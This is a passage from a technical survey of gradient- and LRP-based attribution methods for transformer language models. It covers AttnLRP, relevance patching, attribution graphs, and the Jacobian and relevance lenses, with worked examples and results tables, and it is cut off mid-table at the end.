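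Biases also receive a share of the relevance. If the neuron in the first example had a bias of 1, its value would be 2. If its relevance were also 2, the inputs would receive 3 and −2, and the bias would receive 1. The scores of the input tokens therefore add up to the logit only in a model without biases. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to test whether an implementation is correct.

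### Normalisation

For the vector (3, 4), the divisor in RMSNorm is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$, and the output is (0.85, 1.13). Suppose the metric is the sum of the two outputs, 1.98. Gradient times input assigns a score of 0.14 to the first entry and −0.14 to the second. The scores sum to zero because multiplying both entries by the same positive number, such as 2, leaves the output unchanged.

The LRP rule holds the divisor at 3.54. The scores are then 3/3.54 = 0.85 and 4/3.54 = 1.13, which add up to 1.98.

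Normalisation layers add a small constant $c$ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient times input passes on a fraction $c/(\mathrm{Var} + c)$ of the relevance through LayerNorm, which is about one millionth for a variance of 1 and a typical $c$ of $10^{-6}$. Modern transformers normalise the residual stream just before the unembedding, so every path to a logit goes through this step. With ordinary gradients, the scores of everything in the final stream therefore sum to almost zero, however large the logit difference is.

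Holding the divisor constant introduces error, because removing an activation changes the divisor. If the second entry of (3, 4) were zero, the output would be (1.41, 0), and the metric would fall by 0.57. The LRP score of 1.13 is twice this effect, and the gradient score of −0.14 has the wrong sign.

### Activation functions and gates

Newer models often replace ReLU with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the logistic function, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = -1$, the output is −0.27 and the slope is 0.07, so gradient times input gives the input a score of −0.07, about a quarter of the output. The identity rule holds $\sigma(x)$ constant, so the coefficient is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ and the score is −0.27, the whole output. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, has the same form with a different multiplier. The rule changes nothing for ReLU, because the slope and the ratio of output to input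 are either both 0 or both 1.

The identity-rule coefficient is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. It therefore predicts exactly what happens when the input is set to zero. It can be more or less accurate than the gradient for other changes:

| Change in input, starting from −1 | True change in SiLU | Gradient estimate | Identity-rule estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
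| to −0.9 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| to 0 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| to 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The slope of SiLU is negative for inputs below about −1.28. At −2, the slope is −0.09 but the identity-rule coefficient is 0.12, so the two methods give opposite signs for the effect of raising the input.

Llama and many other models also have gated MLPs, which compute two vectors from the residual stream, apply SiLU to one, and multiply the two entry by entry. Suppose one such product is 2 × 3 = 6. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, for a total of 12, while the half rule assigns 3 to each. Writing the product as $\tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 ab$ and detaching the second term implements the half rule by halving the gradient. Gradient Interaction Modifications, a method by Edin and colleagues, halves gradients at products in the same way.

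Setting either factor to zero would lower the output by 6, so gradient times input correctly gives the effect of removing one factor. The half rule instead splits the output between the two factors. But the double counting compounds with depth. If an activation reaches the output through ten successive products, and both factors of each product depend on it, ordinary gradients multiply its relevance by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

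Another option is to treat one factor as a gate and the other as the signal. Holding the gate constant gives the signal all 6. Ali and colleagues use this rule for attention.

### Attention with frozen weights

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with attention scores of 1.10 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With a weight of 1, the tokens' values would add 4 and 2 to the metric, so the head adds 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, which makes the head linear in its values. The values then get relevances of 3 and 0.5, which sum to 3.5, so relevance is conserved.

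With ordinary gradients, the values get the same 3 and 0.5, but the query and the keys each get another 0.41 for their effect on the weights, so the total is 4.32. Ali and colleagues proved that the excess over 3.5 is twice the attention-weighted covariance between attention scores and values. Here the covariance is 0.41, which is positive because the head attends more to the token with the larger value.

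Freezing the attention weights removes the excess but assigns no relevance to queries and keys. This is a serious omission for indirect object identification, where the signal that "John" is repeated acts through the name movers' queries. No relevance flows back along this path, so the heads that produce the signal receive relevance only for their effects through other paths. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also freeze the attention weights in relevance patching.

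### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP to queries and keys. Their method applies the half rule to the product of weights and values, sends the weights' relevance back through the softmax, and applies the half rule again to the product of queries and keys. If $x_i$ is an attention score, $s_i$ its weight and $R_i$ the relevance of that weight, the score receives

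$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big).$$

This is gradient times input for the softmax alone. In the example, the half rule assigns relevances of 1.5 and 0.25 to the two weights. The first score then receives 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.75) = 0.21, and the second score receives nothing because its value is zero. The query and the keys each get half of that 0.21.

| Part of the head | Gradient times input | Frozen weights | AttnLRP |
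|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Second value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Query | 0.41 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Keys | 0.41 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Total | 4.32 | 3.50 | 1.96 |

AttnLRP passes on only 1.96 of the 3.5 in relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because softmax still outputs weights of $1/N$ when all $N$ scores are zero. They treat that default output as a kind of bias, which absorbs relevance as biases do in linear layers.

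Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, for example by dividing the bias's share equally among the scores. This can assign nonzero relevance to a score of zero. Since $R_i = a_i \rho_i$, the coefficient $\rho_i$ would then have to be infinite, and the next step backward divides by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues tried such rules on one question, relevances reached magnitudes of $10^{15}$, whereas they stayed between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP or frozen weights.

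If the query in the example were zero, the head would attend equally to both tokens and its output would fall from 3.5 to 3. Gradient times input gives the closest estimate of this drop of 0.5, and it also gives the exact effect of removing either value. The LRP rules therefore make the estimates worse for a single head, and any advantage they have must come from how errors build up over many layers.

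Achtibat and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by deleting the prompt's tokens in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant in one run and the least relevant in another. They then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a better ranking.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
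| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with frozen attention | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

In Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP gave its highest score to a token inside the correct answer for 96% of questions about a text, compared with 50% for LRP with frozen attention and 56% for gradient times input. In Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP reached 94% and LRP with frozen attention 91%. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the larger gap in Mixtral to its gated MLPs and to the additional softmax it uses to choose between several MLPs for each token, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the attention rules.

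*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You et al., 2025) reports a different result on BERT base. The study masked one token at a time, measured the change in the logit, and correlated these leave-one-out effects with attribution scores. On single sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with frozen attention, 0.22 with AttnLRP and −0.05 with integrated gradients. On full reviews the two LRP methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Freezing attention helped most in the middle and later layers. The paper attributes the divergence to the softmax rule, a linear approximation that can entirely miss the effect of removing a token when several attention scores are large and similar.

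They also ran a deletion test like that of Achtibat and colleagues. AttnLRP did slightly better than frozen attention on sentences (0.83 to 0.79) and worse on full reviews (6.36 to 6.75). Ranking tokens by their true leave-one-out effects gave only 0.78 and 3.14. Even the exact effects of removing single tokens are thus a poor guide to the effect of removing many, probably because reviewers state their verdict several times in a long review. The choice between the two LRP methods therefore depends partly on which of these effects one wants to predict, and also on the model, since frozen attention found the subject of a verb more often than AttnLRP in GPT-2 and less often in Llama.

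### One function, two sets of scores

The main objection to LRP is that its scores depend on how a function is written. You and colleagues illustrate this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the values are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. A network can compute it in two ways:

- As $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$. The half rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1 x_2$, which splits into 6 and 6. The relevances are 6, 6 and 12.
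- As $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$. Now $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. The relevances are 12, 6 and 6.

The two networks always give the same output, so nothing in their behaviour could justify the difference. Both sets of scores sum to 24, so conservation doesn't help to choose between them. Integrated gradients and gradient times input each give the same scores for both networks, because derivatives depend only on the function. Gradient times input gives 24 to each factor, which is the true effect of setting any one of them to zero, but those scores sum to 72. For a product, no method can both conserve relevance and match the effects of single removals.

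You and colleagues also tested the objection on a small trained network. They used linear attention, which has no softmax, so a program can multiply the queries, keys and values in either order. Two networks with the same weights but different orders classified images of handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, when it should have been 1. The scores' correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

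As a remedy, You and colleagues propose rewriting the network in a standard form before propagating relevance, so that a larger block of attention counts as one operation. Researchers working on image networks similarly merged batch normalisation into the layer before it. The remedy would work for the three-way product. Achtibat and colleagues proved that an equal split among $N$ factors follows from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, so treating the product as one operation gives 8, 8 and 8. Real attention would still need a rule for the whole block, including the softmax. You and colleagues did not derive one, and their workshop version leaves the remedy to future work.

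The example exaggerates the problem for existing language models. In standard attention, the softmax between the two products prevents regrouping them, and You and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct test. Regrouping linear layers does not change the scores under the zero rule, which is the ordinary derivative. Grouping can affect the scores where a rule departs from the derivative, at gates, normalisation and attention, but there the architecture mostly fixes the order of operations. Two researchers who apply the same rules to the same model will usually get the same scores.

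The choice of rule is a bigger source of arbitrariness. For the product 2 × 3, the half rule assigns 3 to each factor, while freezing the first factor assigns it 0 and the second factor 6. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), applies rules to each operation that the programming library records, which avoids the need for separate code for every architecture. With this approach, the scores can also depend on how a programmer wrote a formula.

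### The case for the rules

Defenders of LRP reply that its rules are not arbitrary, because they repair specific faults in the gradient. Ali and colleagues calculated how much relevance each type of layer gains or loses under gradient times input, found large errors in attention and LayerNorm, and changed the rules only for those two. Achtibat and colleagues derived the same normalisation rule from a linear approximation around zero. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) used conservation to extend LRP to Mamba, a type of language model whose processing time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

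Checking for conservation can also reveal faults in LRP itself. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing rules for transformers violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position.

This argument explains why the gradient needs correcting in certain layers, but it doesn't determine which correction to use. Both groupings of $x_1 x_2 x_3$ conserve relevance, as do the half rule and the frozen gate. Defending the rules therefore also requires evidence that they give better scores.

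To check their rules, Ali and colleagues first compared the sum of the LRP scores with the model's output. The sum closely followed the output, with small deviations that they attribute to biases. For a transformer trained on handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output. They then started from a text of blank tokens and measured the average probability of the correct class as they restored the real tokens from most to least relevant.

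| Rules applied | Single sentences | Full film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Frozen attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Frozen normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from freezing normalisation. Freezing attention adds little, and on full reviews it made the scores slightly worse when used alone. Freezing attention helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens and measured the squared error in the logits. On single sentences, freezing normalisation lowered the error from 2.10 to 1.78, and freezing attention as well lowered it to 1.56.

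In image models, the rule for linear layers matters more than the rule for attention. Achtibat and colleagues ran their deletion test on a vision transformer, where LRP with frozen attention scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. Switching to AttnLRP raised the latter score only to 6.19. They saw no comparable noise in language models and used the epsilon rule there.

These tests all concern the input. For the model's internal parts, Achtibat and colleagues mainly offer a demonstration. They used AttnLRP to find neurons in the small language model Phi-1.5 that were relevant to completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One neuron in layer 17 responded to texts about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another, found with a prompt about sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".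 The intervention confirms that these neurons can influence the topic. It is weak evidence for AttnLRP's ranking of neurons, because amplifying any neuron that promotes words about sweets might have done the same, and they did not compare AttnLRP's choice with another method's.

The results of You and colleagues also weaken their own objection. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two linear-attention networks, as it must, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out effects. On BERT the correlation was close to zero, well below that of either version of LRP. It is reasonable to require that an attribution method's scores not depend on how a function is written, but in these experiments the method that met this requirement was worse at predicting the effect of removing a token.

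## Relevance patching: the method, its results and its relatives

The best reason to use LRP's rules would be evidence that they predict the effects of interventions better than ordinary gradients do. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this in language models. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), estimates the results of activation patching for every component at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass, the same number as attribution patching.

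### One changed term

Both methods multiply the change in a component's activation by a coefficient for that component:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x_{\text{original}}}\right]$$

$$\hat{c}_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big) \cdot \rho_n\Big|_{x_{\text{original}}}\right]$$

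Here $\rho_n$ is the propagation coefficient, which LRP calculates backward from the output metric on the original prompt. The two formulas are otherwise the same.

The algorithm also changes in only one place. Before running the original prompt, the experimenter applies the LRP rules to the normalisation layers, the activation functions and any gated MLPs, which changes their derivatives but not their outputs. The experimenter then follows the four steps of attribution patching, and the backward pass returns $\rho_n$ instead of the gradient.

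Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also list freezing attention weights as an optional rule for transformers, but they did not use it in their experiments. Queries and keys therefore kept their ordinary gradients, so a component's score could include its effect on where later heads attend. This matters for indirect object identification, where the signal about the repeated name acts through queries. However, this version of RelP makes the same errors as attribution patching when attention is saturated, and it does not conserve relevance through attention layers.

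If the replacement activation is zero, the RelP score is $-n \cdot \rho_n$, which is the component's LRP relevance with the sign reversed. For any other replacement, conservation does not guarantee that the scores within a layer add up to the change in the metric, because the coefficients are computed from the original prompt alone and the change in activation depends on both prompts.

### One SiLU unit

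Suppose the component is the input to a SiLU unit, and the metric is the unit's output. On the original prompt the input is 4, so the output is $4\,\sigma(4) = 3.93$. Under the identity rule, the RelP coefficient is $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. The ordinary gradient, which is the slope of the curve at 4, is 1.053.

| Input after patching | True change in output | RelP estimate | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
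| 3 | −1.07 | −0.98 | −1.05 |
| 0 | −3.93 | −3.93 | −4.21 |
| −4 | −4.00 | −7.86 | −8.42 |

RelP is exact for the patch to zero, as the identity rule always is. The gradient is more accurate for the small patch. For the patch to −4, both estimates are about twice the true change, because SiLU is almost flat for negative inputs and neither coefficient reflects that. So the identity rule is not generally a better approximation than the gradient for a single unit.

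The rule for normalisation can make a larger difference. In the earlier example of a stream that changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the gradient estimate was 0, while holding the divisor constant gave the correct answer, −1. The rule can also introduce an error. If the patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (2, 0), dividing by the length gives (1, 0) both times, so the true change in the first entry is 0. The gradient correctly gives 0, but RelP gives +1. The rule works well when the patch changes a vector's direction and leaves its length about the same. This is probably common with matched prompts that differ only in a few names, so such prompts are a favourable test for RelP.

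### Agreement with patching in eight models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 prompt pairs from three templates for indirect object identification, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The patch prompt swaps the two names, and the metric is the logit difference between the two answers. They scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs with activation patching, attribution patching (AtP) and RelP. The table gives the Pearson correlation of the AtP and RelP scores with the activation patching scores.

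| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
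| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was slightly better. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP.

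For attention outputs, the difference was 0.03 or less in six of the eight models. Attribution patching was already accurate in those six, with correlations of 0.88 or more, so RelP had little room to improve on it. In the other two, GPT-2 large and Qwen2-7B, attribution patching did poorly and RelP did much better.

The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated MLPs, so for these five models RelP differs from ordinary gradients only in its rules for normalisation and activation functions. These two rules therefore account for the whole improvement, but the correlations do not show how much each contributed. When Ali and colleagues tested LRP on input tokens, most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule.

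Pearson correlation ignores scale. If four components have true effects of 4, 1, 0 and −1, a method that estimates them as 8, 2, 0 and −2 has a correlation of 1 although it doubles every effect. The table therefore shows that RelP gets the relative sizes of effects about right, which is enough for ranking components but not for predicting how far the metric would move.

Second, one large effect can dominate the correlation. Estimates of 0, 1, 0 and −1 for the same four components are right in three cases, but their correlation with the true effects is only 0.38. This may explain the very low values for attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues single out the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small as a place where the linear estimate is unreliable. Nanda had described that layer as an extension of the embedding. A correlation of 0.195 for MLP outputs could result mostly from the error at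 that layer, so it does not mean that attribution patching misjudged every MLP.

RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. Its scores there had correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 with the true effects, so a straight-line fit to them would explain only 30% to 39% of the variation in those effects. In Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller model from the same family, the correlations were all above 0.92. RelP might therefore become less accurate as models grow, but only one model had more than about 2 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot establish this.

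### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select the parts of a circuit. They searched the sparse autoencoders that Marks and colleagues had trained on Pythia-70M for features that make a verb agree with its subject. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have". They found the circuits on 300 prompts and tested them on another 100.

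RelP's circuits retained about as much of the model's performance as those found by integrated gradients with 10 steps, and RelP needed only a single backward pass. They retained more when the circuits consisted of neurons, and also when feature circuits left out the autoencoders' error terms for attention and MLP layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also measured completeness, which is how much performance remains after removing the circuit, ideally 0. Removing a few features reduced performance drastically, while a similar effect required removing hundreds of neurons.

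This experiment is weaker evidence for RelP than the first. Like Marks and colleagues, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation. Marks and colleagues had needed integrated gradients in the earliest layers, so leaving those layers out gave that method little chance to show an advantage. The experiment also did not include plain attribution patching, so it is unclear how much the LRP rules helped.

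Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that RelP requires choosing rules for each architecture, while ordinary gradients work on any model. They think the small gains on attention outputs call for a closer analysis of gradients in attention and a more careful choice of rules there. They tested RelP only on small and medium-sized models, using prepared prompt pairs and metrics for a single output token. They leave free-form text, and cases where nobody knows a suitable patch prompt, for future work.

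### Attribution graphs

Circuit tracing also changes the backward pass, but it needs only one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affected one another and the output on that prompt.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the reconstructed output of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

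$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The team chose prompts that the model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure.

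A 50% match is too low for explaining individual outputs, so the second step adapts the replacement to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back as constants and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The adapted model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. It is also linear from one feature to the next, apart from a threshold that a feature must pass to become active.

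The score of an edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation. The backward pass treats attention weights, normalisation divisors and the outputs of the original MLPs as constants. This is gradient times input in a model whose gradient does not change along the way, so the incoming edges add up exactly to the target's input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, point out that one backward pass from a target gives the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes. Their library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters.

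For example, suppose two source features have activations of 2 and 3, with derivatives of 1.5 and −0.5, and an error term adds 0.5. The edge scores are 3, −1.5 and 0.5, so the target's input is 2. If the target's threshold is 1, its activation is also 2. Switching off the first source lowers the input by 3, to −1, but lowers the activation by only 2, to 0. Edge scores therefore give the exact effect on the target's input, but not always on its activation.

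In this example and in real graphs, "exact" refers to the adapted model. The original model produces the same output on this prompt but may compute it differently and may respond differently to changes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed features in the original model and compared the results with the graph. Across prompts, the two generally agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

RelP and attribution graphs both hold normalisation divisors constant, but they treat MLPs and attention differently. RelP sends relevance through the original MLPs with an altered slope, whereas attribution graphs block that route and use transcoder features instead. Attribution graphs also freeze attention, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. RelP did not freeze attention in its published tests.

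Ameisen and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out. They prompted the 18-layer model with "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to features for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affects attention, which the graph does not explain. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that adds this missing part by explaining attention weights through interactions between features.

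### The Jacobian lens

Gradients can also serve to read an activation instead of explaining an output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats every layer as if it stored information in the same coordinates. The J-lens first translates the residual stream into the coordinates of the final layer, using an average matrix of derivatives:

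$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\; i,\; j \ge i}\; \frac{\partial z_j(x)}{\partial h_{\ell,i}(x)}.$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ of prompt $x$, and $z_j(x)$ is the final residual stream at position $j$. The average is over all positions $i$, all positions $j \ge i$, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalisation, unembedding matrix and softmax. The output is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, at the same position or later ones.

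Fitting the lens takes a lot of computation, but only once per model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) states that each prompt requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each entry of the residual stream. For 25 prompts and the 2,560 entries of Qwen3.5-4B, the total is 64,000 backward passes, which software can run in batches. Afterwards, reading an activation takes a single matrix product.

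The J-lens is closely related to gradient times input. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) show in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a token's rank depends only on the dot product of the activation with a vector specific to that token. If we ignore the divisor in the final normalisation, this vector is the gradient of the token's logit, averaged over contexts. The J-lens therefore uses an average gradient from other prompts, where gradient times input uses the gradient on the current prompt.

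Gurnee and colleagues use this averaging to isolate the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. They argue that the derivatives from a single prompt mix that tendency with how the model uses the concept in that context.

The attribution score and the lens score can differ widely. Suppose an activation is (2, 1). On the current prompt, the gradient of the logit for "Paris" is (0, 0.5), because later layers don't use the first entry. Averaged over many prompts, the gradient is (1, 0.5). The attribution score for "Paris" uses the current gradient and is 0.5, while the lens score uses the average and is 2.5. "Paris" could therefore come first in the lens readout even though the activation has little effect on that word for this prompt.

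*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the J-lens to ordinary statistics. If activations follow a normal distribution, the average of the derivatives equals the slope of the best straight-line fit from activations to later final-layer states:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

In that case, a lens built from derivatives gives the same matrix as one fitted to correlations. If the distribution isn't normal, the two matrices can differ. For example, suppose $f(h) = h^3$. If $h$ follows a standard normal distribution, the average derivative and the fitted slope are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the derivative is 3 at both values, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that this mismatch and the error from treating a curved function as linear both grew with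 a layer's distance from the output.

### The R-lens

Gurnee and colleagues report that J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Barez and colleagues add that in the last layers the readouts converge towards the model's output, and an analyst learns little from them. The noise in early layers may arise because early activations contain nothing that maps onto words, or because the gradients accumulate errors as they pass back through many layers.

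The R-lens is meant to remove the second cause. It uses the same formula as the J-lens but calculates the matrix with RelP's rules for normalisation, activation functions and gates. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the developers' release page, contains matched pairs of the two lenses for eight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. The lenses in each pair come from the same 25 prompts and forward passes, and differ only in the backward pass.

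The developers tested the lenses on concepts that a model needs but does not write, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The R-lens placed such concepts among its top ten tokens more often than the J-lens in all but two of the models, and its advantage grew with model size. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at the token "Jordan" from layer 4, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 20. Both lenses read the same activations, so the R-lens's cleaner readouts suggest that at least part of the J-lens's noise came from the gradients.

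The comparison partly favours the R-lens because its developers tried several sets of extra rules for two of the eight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and released the variant that read best for each. These are two of the three mixture-of-experts models in the comparison, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. The R-lens had its largest advantage on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The released lenses for the other six models use only the standard rules.

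Other researchers have since used both lenses, with mixed results. Gong and colleagues built a method for reading concepts that span several tokens. In a sentence about an object whose gravity traps light, the J-lens can show only the fragment "black", and their method uses such fragments to propose and score whole phrases like "black hole". Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens. They read only middle layers, so the R-lens's advantage is not limited to early layers.

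Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, found no such benefit. They used the lenses to find directions for doubt and certainty in Qwen3.5, then measured how well an activation's alignment with those directions at the end of the model's reasoning predicted wrong answers. The two lenses' scores were strongly correlated across layers, and the R-lens was no better in early layers. Perhaps the model computes its overall confidence only in later layers, in which case a better lens could not find it earlier.

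### Where attribution ends and readout begins

RelP, an attribution method, and the R-lens, a readout method, use almost the same backward pass, so using gradients does not distinguish attribution from readout. RelP fixes a prompt and an output metric, and scores components by how much they affected that output. The R-lens fixes an activation and uses coefficients from other prompts to score every token in the vocabulary. Better coefficients can improve both scores, but the R-lens would still not show what determined a particular answer.

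Testing whether a concept in the readout affected the model's answer requires an intervention. The R-lens paper reports one on 30 two-step questions, which removed the direction for the unstated concept from the activations at one token position. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell further with the R-lens direction removed than with the J-lens or logit-lens direction removed. This suggests that the R-lens finds directions these models use more heavily, which the readout alone would not have shown.

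A later version, the J++-lens, is closer to a trained probe. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how it sorts activations into eight clusters, calculates an average matrix for each with LRP rules, and adds the matrices with weights fitted to labelled tasks:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

Clusters get more weight when their matrices reveal a known intermediate step, such as "heart" for the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?" The lens gives better readings than the J-lens, but it combines LRP with clustering and labelled examples, so the improvement can't be credited to the LRP rules alone.

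## How attributions are tested, and how the methods rank

One test of an attribution method is how well its scores correlate with activation patching results, and relevance patching did well on it. Researchers also test attribution scores by removing the highest-scoring words, or by building a circuit from the top-ranked components and running it alone. These tests measure different things, and a method that does well on one can do no better than chance on another.

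### What correlation with patching leaves out

Correlation ignores scale, is sensitive to a single large effect, and misses whatever the patching experiment misses. If two heads can compensate for each other, near-zero scores for both count as correct, but a circuit built from the top-scoring components would leave out both and fail. High correlation shows that a method estimates the effects of single replacements well, but is weaker evidence about which components the model needs together.

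### Deleting and keeping words

Researchers usually test input-token attributions the way they tested LRP, with deletion and retention curves. A deletion curve tracks the output as tokens are removed in order of score, and a retention curve tracks it as they are added back to an empty text. Both tests damage the text, and both can miss a word that matters if another word carries the same information.

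Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler version in 2024. They treat each token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token, and replace the embeddings of the other tokens with zeros. Let $\Delta_0$ be the change in the model's next-token probabilities when every embedding is zero, $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the change when tokens survive with a probability equal to their score, and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the change when they disappear with that probability. The two metrics are

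$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}.$$

Soft-NS measures sufficiency, which is how well the high-scoring words preserve the prediction, and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness, which is how much removing those words changes it. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these metrics. A method whose scores are larger on average keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, which tends to raise both results even if the scores are in a poor order. They measured this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

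| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
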